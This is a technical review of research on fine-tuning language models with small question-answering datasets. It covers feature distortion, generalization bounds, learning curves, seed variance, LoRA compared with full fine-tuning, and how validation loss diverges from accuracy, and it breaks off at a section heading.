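In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) studied what goes wrong when the output layer does start with random weights. Their simplified model computes $f(x) = v \cdot Bx$. The matrix $B$ stands for the pretrained layers, which turn an input into features, and $v$ is the new output layer.

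After one training example with error $e$ (the prediction minus the correct answer), a gradient step changes the features of any other input $u$ by

$$-2\eta\, e\, v\,(x\cdot u)$$

If $u$ is orthogonal to $x$, then $x \cdot u = 0$ and its features don't change. Training therefore changes features only for inputs similar to the training examples. The output layer adapts to these changed features and then produces wrong outputs from the unchanged ones.

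A small example shows how bad this can get. Suppose the correct answer is always $x_1 + x_2$, and pretraining has produced the perfect feature, $B = (1, 1)$. The output layer is a single number that should be 1. The only training example is the input $(1, 0)$, with the answer 1.

- Freezing $B$ and training only $v$ gives $v = 1$, which is right for every input.
- Training both in very small steps from $v = 3$ ends at $v \approx 2.85$ and $B \approx (0.35, 1)$. The model gets the training example exactly right, since $2.85 \times 0.35 \approx 1$. For the new input $(0, 1)$ it answers 2.85, when the truth is 1.

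The bad starting value of $v$ caused the damage. It produced a large error, and training removed part of that error by changing a feature that was already correct. If $v$ had started at 1, training would have left both $v$ and the feature unchanged.

Kumar and colleagues then tested real networks on image datasets, each with at least 20,000 training examples, and checked accuracy both on images from the same source and on images from ten different sources:

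| Method | Same source (%) | Different source (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1 | 59.3 |
| Output layer only | 82.9 | 66.2 |
| Output layer first, then everything | 85.7 | 68.9 |

Training the output layer first gave the best average on both measures. It also changed the features 10 to 100 times less than ordinary fine-tuning did.

This failure differs from overfitting in the strict sense. Even when the team used the different-source test images to choose when to stop training, full fine-tuning reached 61.3%, while training the output layer alone reached 67.1%. Full fine-tuning did worse on these images at every stage of training, so stopping at a different epoch could not fix the problem.

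These results are mostly about distribution shift, but they may also matter for small datasets because, as Kumar and colleagues point out, a very small training set may not cover even its own source. Some new questions from that source would then have little in common with any training question, and the same distortion could make the model's answers to them worse. Extending results from a linear model and some image experiments to language in this way is plausible, but it needs testing on questions. The theory is at least consistent with the bridge team's report that a frozen BERT did poorly, since it predicts that full fine-tuning does better on same-source questions whenever the pretrained features are imperfect.

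### Bounds published in 2025 and 2026

Bounds have become much tighter since the calculation for BERT above. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) trained a model with 4 billion parameters on mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, rewarding it for correct answers. They could guarantee an accuracy on new problems that was only 6 to 11 points below the model's measured accuracy.

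They did this by compressing what the model had learned. They first trained a model with ordinary LoRA, then trained a second copy to imitate it while adjusting only 3,984 numbers, and rounded each of those numbers to one of five values. The whole update took between 3,426 and 7,987 bits, about as much as the 200 directions above.

However, these bounds were computed with between 438,908 and 2.5 million examples. With the smallest of these updates and $n = 200$, the formula subtracts about 2.8 from the training accuracy, so the bound is negative and guarantees nothing. Ordinary LoRA on the same model gave no guarantee even with hundreds of thousands of examples.

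Other recent results have similar limits:

- *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) gives a bound that beats random guessing only from about 28,000 samples for one model and 55,000 for another.
- *Sharp Generalization Bounds for Foundation Models with Asymmetric Randomized Low-Rank Adapters* (2025) proves that the gap for a version of LoRA grows at most like $\sqrt{r/n}$, ignoring logarithmic factors, and that this rate cannot be improved in general. It predicts that four times as many questions halve the bound, but gives no figure for a particular dataset.
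- Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker (2026), in *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds*, calculate how far a trained model could change if some of its training examples had been different. A model that hardly changes cannot depend much on memorising any one of them. They applied this to language models only by training a classifier on top of frozen ones, and the bounds get looser with more layers and longer training.

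*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) notes that earlier generalization bounds for large language models apply to compressed versions, such as Llama 2 with its weights reduced to 2 bits each, and may not hold for the original models that people use.

One bound does work with a few hundred examples, but it covers choosing a prompt, not changing the model's weights. Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, used 150 to 300 labelled examples to search for the best instruction for a fixed model to detect hate speech. Their bound replaces $\ln|H|$ with a term that is larger when a language model assigns the chosen instruction a lower probability beforehand. "Is this hate speech?" is a very natural question, so its term was only about 17, compared with 2,218 for 200 directions.

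The result guaranteed, with 90% confidence, an error rate below 46.8%, while the measured error was 11.2%. For a yes-or-no task, that guarantee is barely better than chance, yet it is still the strongest of these results at this size. None of these bounds is useful to a developer for weights fine-tuned on 200 questions, and a separate test set works far better.

### Predictions that experiments can check

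The theory is more useful for making predictions. The first is that the gap between performance on training questions and on new ones should shrink as the number of training questions, $n$, grows. The bounds fall in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so going from 200 questions to 800 would halve them. The actual gap may follow a different curve, since the bounds only limit how large it can be. Closed-book questions about unrelated facts are the most likely exception, because learning one fact may not help with another.

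Better pretraining should also shrink the gap, even with the same model size and number of fine-tuning questions. An experiment has to hold model size fixed to show this, because larger models also tend to have lower intrinsic dimensions.

The last prediction is that, among models that answer every training question correctly, those whose weights stayed closer to their pretrained values should do better on new questions. Training the output layer first, or phrasing the task to resemble pretraining, should therefore help. Extra epochs could hurt, because they keep moving the weights. None of these theories predicts whether held-out accuracy will fall or, if it does, at which epoch the fall will start.

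## Experiments that vary the number of training questions

In theory, a model should do better on new questions as its training set grows. To measure how much better, researchers take a large dataset, train the same model on random subsets of different sizes, and plot its accuracy on held-out questions against the number of training questions. This plot is called a learning curve.

### F1 with 100 to 1,600 questions

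In *Fine-tuning Strategies for Domain Specific Question Answering under Low Annotation Budget Constraints*, Guo, Diefenbach and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on four extractive datasets covering COVID-19 papers (from COVID-QA), commercial contracts, film plots and video games. The video-game questions are short keyword queries, for example about a game's developer.

The team sampled 2,000 questions from each dataset and used five-fold cross-validation, so each run had 400 test questions and up to 1,600 for training. They reported F1, which here measures the word overlap between the predicted and correct answers on a scale from 0 to 100.

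They compared nine ways to use SQuAD and the domain questions, each with and without further pretraining on the domain's documents, for a total of 18 strategies. This table shows four of the strategies without further pretraining, with F1 averaged over the four datasets. The zero column gives the F1 of a model trained on SQuAD alone.

| Training data | 0 | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 | 1,200 | 1,600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
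| Domain questions only | – | 16.0 | 31.7 | 45.9 | 61.4 | 64.3 | 66.6 |
| SQuAD first, then domain questions | 47.0 | 56.7 | 61.4 | 64.9 | 67.5 | 68.9 | 69.9 |
| SQuAD and domain questions mixed | 47.0 | 61.4 | 64.0 | 66.7 | 68.6 | 69.9 | 70.7 |
| Mixed, with three copies of each domain question | 47.0 | 63.2 | 65.4 | 67.2 | 68.5 | 69.2 | 69.7 |

With the last strategy, the first 200 domain questions added 18 points and the next 1,400 added only 4. Guo and colleagues therefore advise writing either 200 questions or at least 1,600. They say that between those two sizes, doubling the number of questions usually improves performance by 1%, and by 2% at most.

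That is too pessimistic for some domains, as their own results for the same strategy show:

| Dataset | 0 | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 | 1,600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 papers | 53.8 | 62.3 | 63.3 | 64.5 | 64.1 | 64.5 |
| Contracts | 12.2 | 40.0 | 45.0 | 46.0 | 46.6 | 47.6 |
| Film plots | 80.2 | 82.7 | 84.0 | 83.9 | 84.3 | 84.0 |
| Video games | 41.9 | 67.7 | 69.3 | 74.2 | 78.8 | 82.5 |

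On film plots, 1,600 questions were no better than 200. On video games, every doubling after 200 added between 3.7 and 4.9 points.

Much of the early gain probably came from learning what the questions and answers look like. Answers in the contracts dataset average 42 tokens, compared with 3 in SQuAD, so a model trained only on SQuAD would tend to select answers that are far too short. A hundred examples may be enough to correct that. The film questions already resemble SQuAD's, so there was less to gain from training on them.

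Training on 200 domain questions works this well only because the model has already learned from SQuAD how to find answers in a passage. Without SQuAD, the model needed 1,600 domain questions to do about as well as it did with 400 in mixed training. On film plots, training on those 1,600 questions gave an F1 of 80.1, while training on SQuAD alone gave 80.2. Pretraining a model to select spans, as Ram and colleagues did, is another way to teach it to find answers.

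The very low scores without SQuAD may be due to too few training updates rather than overfitting. Guo and colleagues don't report the number of epochs or F1 on the training questions. If the number of epochs was the same for every subset, a model trained on 100 questions got a sixteenth as many updates as one trained on 1,600. Its output layer started from random values, so it may not have learned to answer even its training questions.

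Without training scores, we can't calculate the generalisation gap either. If the models trained on SQuAD first answered every training question perfectly, their average gap fell from 38.7 points at 200 questions to 32.6 at 800, whereas the theoretical bounds halve over that range.

### Mixing in general questions

The standard method is to train on SQuAD first and then on the domain questions. Mixing the two sets uses the same examples in a different order, but it gave a higher average F1 at every domain set size. With 100 domain questions, mixing raised F1 by 10.0 points on video games, 5.0 on COVID-19 papers and 4.3 on film plots, and lowered it by 0.6 on contracts.

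Guo and colleagues expected mixing to limit overfitting because the model has to keep answering general questions while it learns the domain ones. If the last stage of training uses only 200 domain questions, it keeps making the model more confident on those 200, and the loss doesn't penalise damage to what the model learned from SQuAD. In a mixture with roughly 100,000 SQuAD questions, the domain questions are about 0.2% of the examples. If the model memorises a domain answer in a way that makes it worse at finding answers elsewhere, its loss on SQuAD rises and later updates counteract the change.

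The film results fit this explanation. Training on SQuAD and then on 100 film questions lowered F1 from 80.2 to 79.3, while mixing the same questions into the SQuAD training data raised it to 83.6. The 0.9-point drop could be chance, though, because the sampling error is nearly a point even with 2,000 test questions across the five folds.

Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, provide better evidence that general data can help with the target task itself. They pretrained models with 150 million parameters on web text, then fine-tuned them on 4 million tokens of mathematics, code or instructions. They first tuned the learning rate and number of epochs for ordinary fine-tuning, and found that too many epochs raised validation loss. Mixing web text into fine-tuning then lowered validation loss on the target data as much as using 1.09 to 1.87 times as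 much target data would have.

The benefit also appeared in a larger model, Llama 3.1 8B. Mixing in general instructions raised its web navigation accuracy by up to 4.5 points from 32.9%, and mixing in general text raised its score on questions in Basque by up to 2 points.

Kotha and Liang suggest two reasons why mixing helps. It slightly reduces an instability in the first few steps of fine-tuning, and it may counter a tendency to overfit small samples. They demonstrated the second effect only in a toy model. Their target data was also far larger than a typical domain dataset. For comparison, 200 passages of SQuAD's length contain only about 30,000 tokens.

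Repeating the domain questions in the mixture helps only when there are few of them. With 100 questions, including three copies of each raised the average F1 from 61.4 to 63.2. With 1,600 questions, it lowered the average F1 from 70.7 to 69.7 and the F1 on COVID-19 papers from 67.3 to 64.5. The extra copies may have caused overfitting.

### Further pretraining on the domain's documents

Half of the 18 strategies began by training the model further on the domain's own documents with masked-word prediction, the method used to pretrain BERT. Averaged over all strategies and sizes, this changed F1 by −2.5 points on COVID-19 papers, +0.3 on contracts, −0.4 on film plots and −1.0 on video games. Guo and colleagues attribute the poor results to the small amount of text, between 7 and 153 megabytes per domain, compared with 160 gigabytes in RoBERTa's original pretraining.

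Further pretraining affected the strategies differently, which these averages do not show. The largest losses were in models that never trained on the whole of SQuAD. With 200 COVID-19 questions and no SQuAD, further pretraining cut F1 from 35.8 to 17.7. When models trained on SQuAD first and then on 100 domain questions, it raised average F1 over the four datasets from 56.7 to 58.8. With the simple mixture, it made almost no difference at 100 or 200 questions, so a developer who already mixes in SQuAD has little reason to add it.

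Other kinds of domain pretraining may work better. In *FastDoc*, Nandy, Kapadnis and colleagues (2023) trained models to judge which documents are similar and to sort them into categories, instead of predicting hidden words. These models matched or beat several competing models on customer-support, scientific and legal tasks. For TechQA, they still fine-tuned the models on a version of SQuAD first, and results were worse without this step.

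### A formula for the value of more data

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *When Scaling Meets LLM Finetuning*, fitted a formula, known as a scaling law, to the loss of fine-tuned models on test data:

$$L = \frac{A}{X^{\alpha}D^{\beta}} + E$$

Here $D$ is the number of fine-tuning examples, $X is another quantity, such as the number of model parameters, and $E$ is the loss that would remain however much data the model had. The team fitted $A$, $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $E$ separately for each task and method.

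Doubling the data multiplies the first term by $2^{-\beta}$. For translation from English to German, using LoRA on a model with a billion parameters, the fitted values are $A = 2{,}100$, $\alpha = 0.36$, $\beta = 0.081$ and $E = 0.62$. With 10,000 examples, the formula gives

$$L = \frac{2{,}100}{(10^9)^{0.36} \times 10{,}000^{0.081}} + 0.62 \approx 0.57 + 0.62 = 1.19$$

With 20,000 examples, the first term shrinks by 5.5% to 0.54, so the total loss is 1.16. Doubling the data therefore lowers the total loss by less than 3%. To halve the first term, a developer would need about 5,200 times as many examples.

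Full fine-tuning benefits more from extra data than LoRA does. Its $\beta$ ranged from 0.087 to 0.15 across the three tasks, while LoRA's ranged from 0.025 to 0.081. Doubling the data therefore reduces the first term by about 6% to 10% with full fine-tuning and 2% to 5% with LoRA.

The value of more data also depends on the dataset. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), increasing the training set from 5,000 to 15,000 examples lowered validation loss by about 20% on one dataset and 8% on another. *chATLAS* (2026) describes a question-answering system for a particle-physics experiment, including a model that searches the experiment's documents. Fine-tuning this model improved search most over the first few thousand question-answer pairs, and performance then levelled off sooner on one test set than on the other.

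The formula may not hold for a few hundred questions. Zhang, Liu and colleagues fitted it to translation and summarisation, with at least 8,000 examples for LoRA and 100,000 for full fine-tuning. Lin, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Selecting Large Language Model to Fine-tune via Rectified Scaling Law*, started from 200 examples and fine-tuned 30 models in full. At small sizes, the loss fell more slowly than an ordinary power law allows, and the decline then became steeper. Their formula adds a term for what the model already learned in pretraining:

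$$L = \frac{B}{D_l + D^{\beta}} + E$$

The term $D_l$ represents the amount of task data that pretraining was equivalent to. When $D_l$ is much larger than $D^\beta$, adding examples barely changes the denominator. For example, with invented values of $D_l = 50$ and $\beta = 0.5$, going from 200 examples to 400 raises the denominator from 64.1 to 70, which reduces the first term by 8%. Going from 1 million to 2 million reduces it by 28%.

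This formula fitted the measured losses more closely than the older one, with an average error of 0.007 instead of 0.036. None of the three tasks was purely question answering, but Guo and colleagues found a similar slow start with video-game questions. Without SQuAD, F1 rose only from 20 to 30 as the number of training questions grew from 100 to 400, then jumped to 70 at 800.

### When fine-tuning makes a retrieval system worse

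RoBERTa can't mark answers until it has been trained to, but a modern chat model can often answer from a supplied document without fine-tuning. For a chat model, the useful comparison is therefore between its scores before and after fine-tuning.

In *Fine-Tuning or Fine-Failing?*, Barnett, Brannelly and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 and Mixtral with LoRA or QLoRA on 200, 500 or 1,000 question-answer pairs. The questions covered biomedicine, Google searches and research papers on language processing (the Qasper dataset). For each test question, a retrieval system retrieved five chunks of text for the model to use in answering. A language model then scored the answers from 1 to 5 for accuracy and completeness.

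The untuned models scored higher for accuracy in every comparison except one tie. The worst results were on Qasper, where fine-tuning on 200 pairs lowered Llama 2's accuracy from 4.38 to 3.14 and its completeness from 4.55 to 2.35. More data sometimes lowered the scores. Going from 500 pairs to 1,000 reduced Mixtral's accuracy from 4.04 to 3.28 and its completeness from 3.75 to 2.58. The other results showed no clear relationship between the number of pairs and the scores.

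These results seem to contradict those of Guo and colleagues, but the experiments differ in several ways:

- **Starting point.** The untuned Llama 2 already scored 4.38 out of 5 on Qasper, which left little room for improvement. RoBERTa trained on SQuAD alone had an average F1 of only 47.
- **Scoring.** F1 rewards an answer for matching the reference closely, even if it is only a few words long. Barnett and colleagues asked their judge to reward detail. If the training answers were short, fine-tuning could teach the model to write short answers and so lower its score for completeness.
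- **Training format.** Guo and colleagues trained on questions with their passages. Barnett and colleagues don't say whether their training examples included retrieved text. If not, they trained the models to answer from memory and then tested them with documents. *A Comparison of Independent and Joint Fine-tuning Strategies for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) avoids this mismatch by training the answering model on retrieved text.

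The decline itself is also uncertain. Barnett and colleagues tried few training settings and used different prompts and retrieval methods within the system. They scored each answer ten times, which evens out variation in the judge but not differences between training runs. One of their figures must also be wrong. They report that the Mixtral model trained on 500 Qasper pairs lost more than a point of accuracy, but it scored 4.04, so the untuned model would have had to score above the maximum of 5.

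Fine-tuning does help some retrieval systems. In *Self-Augmenting Retrieval for Diffusion Language Models* (2026), it raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 32% to 44% on 500 questions that require combining facts from several articles. In a small test in *FedRAG* (2025), average accuracy over two runs rose from 22.0% to 30.5%. The 2024 result is therefore a reason to test the untuned model, but it doesn't show that fine-tuning generally harms these systems.

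### Recent learning curves that start from zero

*Improving Information Extraction with Learned Queries* (2026) includes a learning curve for Qwen3-8B (2025), which was trained to write questions that help another model extract information from a text. On two larger datasets of 5,000 examples each, training on just 10% of the examples improved on the untuned model. On two smaller datasets of 620 and 2,200 examples, training on 10% (about 62 and 220 examples) made the model worse than the untuned one, but training on all the examples made it better.

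A developer who compared only the fine-tuned versions would see steady improvement and miss the early harm. The paper suggests that the small samples made the model forget some of what it already knew. Overfitting is another possible explanation, and scores on the training examples would help distinguish the two.

*A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025) reports learning curves on bar-exam questions and also includes scores from before fine-tuning. Llama 3 rose from 35.8% correct to its best score, 54%, after only 20 training examples. Llama 2, an older model, needed 225 examples to rise from 18.5% to 37%. Both stayed below the human baseline of 67.5%. Twenty examples cannot teach much law. Part of the gain came from learning to give answers in a format that the scoring program could read, so a score from before fine-tuning can understate what a model knows.

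Untuned scores vary across extraction tasks. *How Small Can You Go?* (2026) tested models that pull merchants' details from records of financial transactions. Fine-tuning raised the F1 of the best untuned model, Qwen 3.5 4B, from 75.8 to 96.6. *PubMedCausal* (2026) tested models on finding causes and effects in biomedical text. Mistral-7B did better without LoRA fine-tuning, while Qwen-7B improved with it on word overlap but not on exact matches.

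### More questions can lower closed-book accuracy

Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, fine-tuned five Llama 2 and Llama 3 models to answer questions about places from memory. They first sorted the facts by how reliably each pretrained model could complete them. Accuracy on new questions improved as the number of training questions increased from 60 to 240, then tended to fall. It was up to 14% lower with 1,920 questions than with 240, and the fall was steepest when the model did not already know the training facts.

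The models trained for just one epoch, so repeated passes over the same questions cannot explain this result. It isn't overfitting in the strict sense either, because each point on the curve comes from a different training set. Ye and colleagues also found that restoring many of the most-changed parameters to their pretrained values could improve accuracy on both the training and test questions. If those changes had mainly stored the training answers, undoing them should have lowered training accuracy.

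Training on more questions did not teach Llama 3 8B the facts it lacked. After training on 1,920 questions, it correctly answered fewer than 2% of the new questions about facts it had not known before, whichever group of facts it had trained on, but 83% to 93% of those about facts it had known well. A specialist who wants a model to learn new facts therefore has little reason to expect the kind of improvement that Guo and colleagues found when they gave the model the passage.

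### What a random subset leaves out

A random sample of 200 questions from a large dataset is usually more varied than a dataset that has only 200 questions. COVID-QA has about 14 questions per article. If they were spread evenly, 200 random questions would cover roughly 110 of its 147 articles and include the work of most of its annotators. A team that wrote questions at the same rate per article and stopped at 200 would have covered about 15 articles. One person might have written them all, repeating the same phrasings and misunderstandings. The bridge dataset is similarly narrow, covering a single chapter of one standard.

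Learning curves from random subsets may therefore overestimate how well a model trained on a small dataset will perform. The small dataset's own test set won't necessarily reveal this, because it has the same narrow coverage and the same author. A model could do well on it by learning that author's habits, then do badly on other people's questions.

Narrow coverage does not always matter, however. *Transforming the Voice of the Customer* (2025) fine-tuned a model to identify customers' needs from what they said about products. Performance improved from 75 examples to 600 and then levelled off. Taking the 600 examples from only four product categories worked as well as taking them from all ten. Customers may express their needs in similar ways whatever the product, but technical questions on different subjects are less likely to be similar.

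More varied training questions can make a model perform worse. *What Matters in LLM-generated Data* (2025) varied the diversity of machine-written questions separately from their number. As diversity increased, a model with 1 billion parameters improved and then got worse, while one with 124 million got steadily worse. The pattern was similar for every dataset size tested, so the number of questions alone is not enough to predict how well a model will do.

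COVID-QA could provide a more direct test. Researchers could train one model on 200 questions from 15 articles and another on 200 questions from all the training articles, then test both on articles new to both models. Repeating this with questions from one annotator and from several would show how much the annotator's phrasing matters.

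## Experiments that keep the questions fixed and vary the training

### Differences between random seeds

Two training runs with the same questions and the same settings can produce models of very different quality. Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020) measured this in *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* by fine-tuning the larger version of BERT 2,100 times on four classification tasks, changing only the random seeds between runs on the same task. One seed set the order of the training examples, and another set the starting values of the output layer, which has 2,048 of the model's 340 million parameters.

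| Task | Training examples | Standard deviation of validation score (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? (RTE) | 2,500 | 6.9 |
| Do two sentences mean the same thing? (MRPC) | 3,700 | 6.1 |
| Is a sentence grammatical? (CoLA) | 8,600 | 10.1 |
| Is a sentence positive or negative? (SST) | 67,000 | 0.3 |

Example order and starting values mattered about equally. On the three smaller tasks, some runs did no better than always giving the most common answer, which explains part of the spread.

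*Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) found a similar pattern with five seeds. The standard deviation was about 4.3 points on RTE but 0.4 on QNLI, which has about 105,000 training examples. QNLI is built from SQuAD, and its task is to decide whether a sentence contains the answer to a question.

A developer can exploit the spread between runs by training many times and keeping the best model. The best RTE run in Dodge and colleagues' experiments reached 77.3%, compared with about 70% in earlier papers that used the same model. But they picked it by its score on 277 validation examples, so part of the improvement was probably luck. In *Revisiting Few-Sample BERT Fine-Tuning*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2020) simulated this kind of selection and checked the selected models on separate test data. The expected test score of the selected model fell when there were too many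 runs to choose from. They recommend 5 or 10 runs.

If a team trains only once per setting, a difference between seeds can look like an effect of the data. *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) describes a 7-billion-parameter model that, with one seed, improved by 14 test items out of 1,000 as its training set grew to 2,600 examples. When results were averaged over three other seeds, the scores for the four dataset sizes were within one item of each other. A confidence interval had suggested that part of the original improvement was real because it included uncertainty from the choice of test items but not from the choice of seed. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the variation between LoRA runs was roughly twice as large as the sampling error that papers usually report.

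Two models can also have the same score but behave differently. Du and Nguyen (2023), in *Measuring the Instability of Fine-Tuning*, give the example of two models that each get half the test questions right, but opposite halves, so the standard deviation of their scores is zero. Two models with 80% accuracy could disagree on as many as 40% of the questions, so Du and Nguyen suggest measuring disagreement as well.

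### Failed runs are not overfitting

Many researchers blamed this instability on the shortage of training examples. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020), in *On the Stability of Fine-Tuning BERT*, tested the idea by cutting QNLI, MRPC and CoLA to 1,000 training examples each and fine-tuning the larger BERT with 25 seeds. When they trained for the usual three epochs, many more runs failed, meaning they did no better than always choosing the most common answer. When they made as many updates as they would have on the full dataset, only one run failed, and results varied between seeds almost as little as with all the data.

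Three epochs on 1,000 examples, in batches of 16, is only about 190 updates. Matching the full QNLI run takes about 19,600 updates, or more than 300 passes through the same 1,000 examples. The extra updates fixed the instability, but accuracy on new examples was still lower than with the full dataset.

The failed runs never learned the training examples, so they had not overfitted. On RTE, their training loss stayed near 0.69, the loss of a model that gives each of two answers a probability of 50%. The gradients in BERT's lower layers were close to zero, so training barely changed those layers.

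Zhang, Wu and colleagues traced much of the problem to a missing step in Adam, the algorithm that sets the size of each update. Adam divides a running average of the gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. Both averages start at zero, which makes them too small early on, and the original BERT code omits the correction for this. Without it, update number $t$ is too large by a factor of

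$$\frac{1-0.9^t}{\sqrt{1-0.999^t}}$$

Without Adam's bias correction, the first update is 3.2 times too large, the tenth 6.5 times and the thousandth 1.3 times. Three epochs on 200 questions in batches of 16 take about 38 updates, and the last of these would still be about five times too large. On RTE, 48% of runs without the correction scored below 55%, which is close to guessing. Restoring the correction greatly reduced the spread of scores between runs.

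Longer training helped even with the correction. Zhang, Wu and colleagues cut several tasks to 1,000 training examples and used validation scores to choose the number of updates. Average test accuracy rose from 78.6% with three epochs to 81.4% on QNLI, and from 52.2% to 67.5% on MNLI, a task similar to RTE.

Mosbach and colleagues recommend training for 20 epochs on small datasets. Combined with the correction, this raised average accuracy on RTE from 50.9% to 67.3%. They also compared 450 RTE models trained with different settings and found no drop in validation accuracy, even when training loss was as low as 0.00001. They conclude that overfitting was not an issue, but their evidence is about accuracy. Validation loss may still have risen, as it did in the Northern Kentucky mathematics model.

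They saw no such instability in the smaller BERT, which is about the size of the one in the bridge study. Failed runs may therefore be less of a concern in the bridge study, although nobody has done the same check on 200 extractive questions.

### LoRA compared with full fine-tuning

The size of the updates also matters when comparing LoRA with full fine-tuning. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge of the AI company Baseten tried a range of learning rates for both methods. They fine-tuned nine models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters for one epoch on 5,000 examples from each of four customer datasets.

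LoRA worked best with a learning rate of about 0.001, and full fine-tuning with about 0.00003. With each method at its best rate, full fine-tuning had a validation loss at least as low as LoRA's in all 72 comparisons, but LoRA typically achieved 98% of full fine-tuning's improvement over the pretrained model. In later experiments with more epochs, LoRA's answers were at least as good as those from full fine-tuning.

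Using the same learning rate for both methods will therefore put at least one of them at a disadvantage. This could explain LoRA's weaker result in the bridge study.

*Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) shows that comparing LoRA with full fine-tuning can be misleading when the learning rates are not tuned. It compared the two methods on classifying prompts as safe or unsafe, using 15 seeds. With learning rates fixed in advance, 10 of the 15 LoRA runs on one model scored below the worst run of full fine-tuning, a result that chance could hardly explain. After the learning rates were tuned, every LoRA run came within one percentage point of full fine-tuning's median.

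Newer versions of LoRA also need their learning rates tuned. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) found that several of them reached about the same accuracy as ordinary LoRA after tuning, but one needed a learning rate more than ten times lower.

LoRA can still be too restrictive if its rank is very low. Another paper titled *How Small Can You Go?*, separate from the study of transaction records, fine-tuned a model with only 60 million parameters to turn questions into database queries. Averaged over three seeds, full fine-tuning got 70% of the queries exactly right and rank-2 LoRA got 31%. LoRA's accuracy improved with rank up to about 16. In O'Neill and colleagues' much larger models, the benefit of raising the rank levelled off at about 64.

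### Training for one to eight epochs

O'Neill and colleagues also trained models on the same 5,000 examples for 1, 2, 4 or 8 epochs. They used two 8-billion-parameter models, each with LoRA and with full fine-tuning, and a 1.7-billion-parameter model.

Validation loss reached its minimum by about two epochs. It then rose steadily through epoch eight for every combination of 8-billion-parameter model, method and task. On the harder tasks, it rose by 40% to 120%. The smaller model's loss rose even faster. LoRA did not prevent the rise.

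A language model also graded the fine-tuned models' answers. The grades held steady or improved through eight epochs, even though the models, judged by loss, overfitted after about two.

O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the grades. A model wrote the training examples and revised each one until it passed the same evaluation that later graded the fine-tuned models. Training a model to imitate these examples more closely could therefore raise its grades even if it made the answers worse in ways the evaluation doesn't cover.

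The experiments also used IFEval, which tests whether a model follows general instructions such as a word limit. Scores fell with more epochs in about half the combinations tested. In one case, full fine-tuning on customer-support examples, the score fell from 0.73 after two epochs to 0.34 after eight. Scores fell about as much with LoRA as with full fine-tuning. Someone who tests only domain questions would miss this loss until users asked for answers in a different format.

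O'Neill and colleagues repeated the LoRA experiments with 10,000 and 15,000 examples to see whether a larger dataset would justify more epochs. For the same amount of training, using 10,000 examples instead of repeating 5,000 lowered validation loss in all 12 comparisons, by 16% on average. Going from 10,000 to 15,000 lowered it by another 5.9%. But training for four epochs always gave a higher loss than the better of one and two epochs, so the best number of epochs hardly changed.

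However, two epochs isn't a sensible rule for a few hundred questions. With a batch size of 8, two epochs is 1,250 updates for 5,000 examples but only 50 for 200. The BERT experiments suggest that so few updates can leave a model unable to answer even its training questions.

### How loss can rise while accuracy stays at 80%

A simple example shows how loss and accuracy can come apart. Suppose a model answers 80% of new yes-or-no questions correctly, and always gives the answer it chooses a probability of $c$. When it is right, its loss is $-\ln c$. When it is wrong, the correct answer has a probability of only $1-c$, so the loss is $-\ln(1-c)$. The average validation loss is

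$$L = -0.8\ln c - 0.2\ln(1-c)$$

If the model gets every training question right with the same confidence, its training loss is just $-\ln c$.

| Probability of chosen answer, $c$ | Training loss | Validation loss | Validation accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.36 | 0.53 | 80 |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 0.50 | 80 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.54 | 80 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.93 | 80 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 1.38 | 80 |

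Validation loss is lowest when $c$ is 0.8, the same as the accuracy. Training keeps pushing $c$ higher, and beyond 0.8 the loss on wrong answers rises more than the loss on right answers falls. When $c$ reaches 0.999, almost all the validation loss comes from the 20% of questions that the model was already getting wrong.

The models in the first and last rows are equally good if users see only the answers, but the last model is much worse if an engineer uses the probabilities to decide which answers to check, because it gives its mistakes a probability of 99.9%.

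Real classifiers show the same divergence. *Switchcraft* (2026) fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small relative of BERT, with 20 seeds for a system that chooses which AI model handles a request. Validation loss was lowest at epochs 4 and 5, but F1 kept improving slightly before levelling off over epochs 7 to 12. The system corrects the overconfidence separately by adjusting the probabilities after fine-tuning. *StutterStigma-TR* (2026) trained BERT to detect stigma about stuttering in Turkish text. Loss was lowest at epoch 4 and macro F1 was highest at epoch 15, although macro F1 changed little in between.

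When a model writes out its reasoning, test loss can also rise while accuracy stays high because the loss compares the model's predictions with one reference solution, although different wording can lead to the same correct answer. In *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks* (2025), 20 epochs of training raised perplexity on the test set to 16, meaning the model gave each token of the reference solutions a probability of about one in 16 on average. Its answers were still more than 70% accurate.

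Multiple-choice accuracy depends only on which option the model rates highest. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) reports pretraining runs in which validation loss rose while the margin between the correct option and the others kept growing.

Validation loss was a reasonable guide to the learning rate, even though it was a poor guide to the number of epochs. When O'Neill and colleagues compared one-epoch runs that differed only in learning rate and batch size, runs with lower loss generally got better grades. The rank correlations ranged from −0.38 to −0.88, where −1 would mean that a lower loss always went with a better grade.

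### Memorising 400 worked solutions

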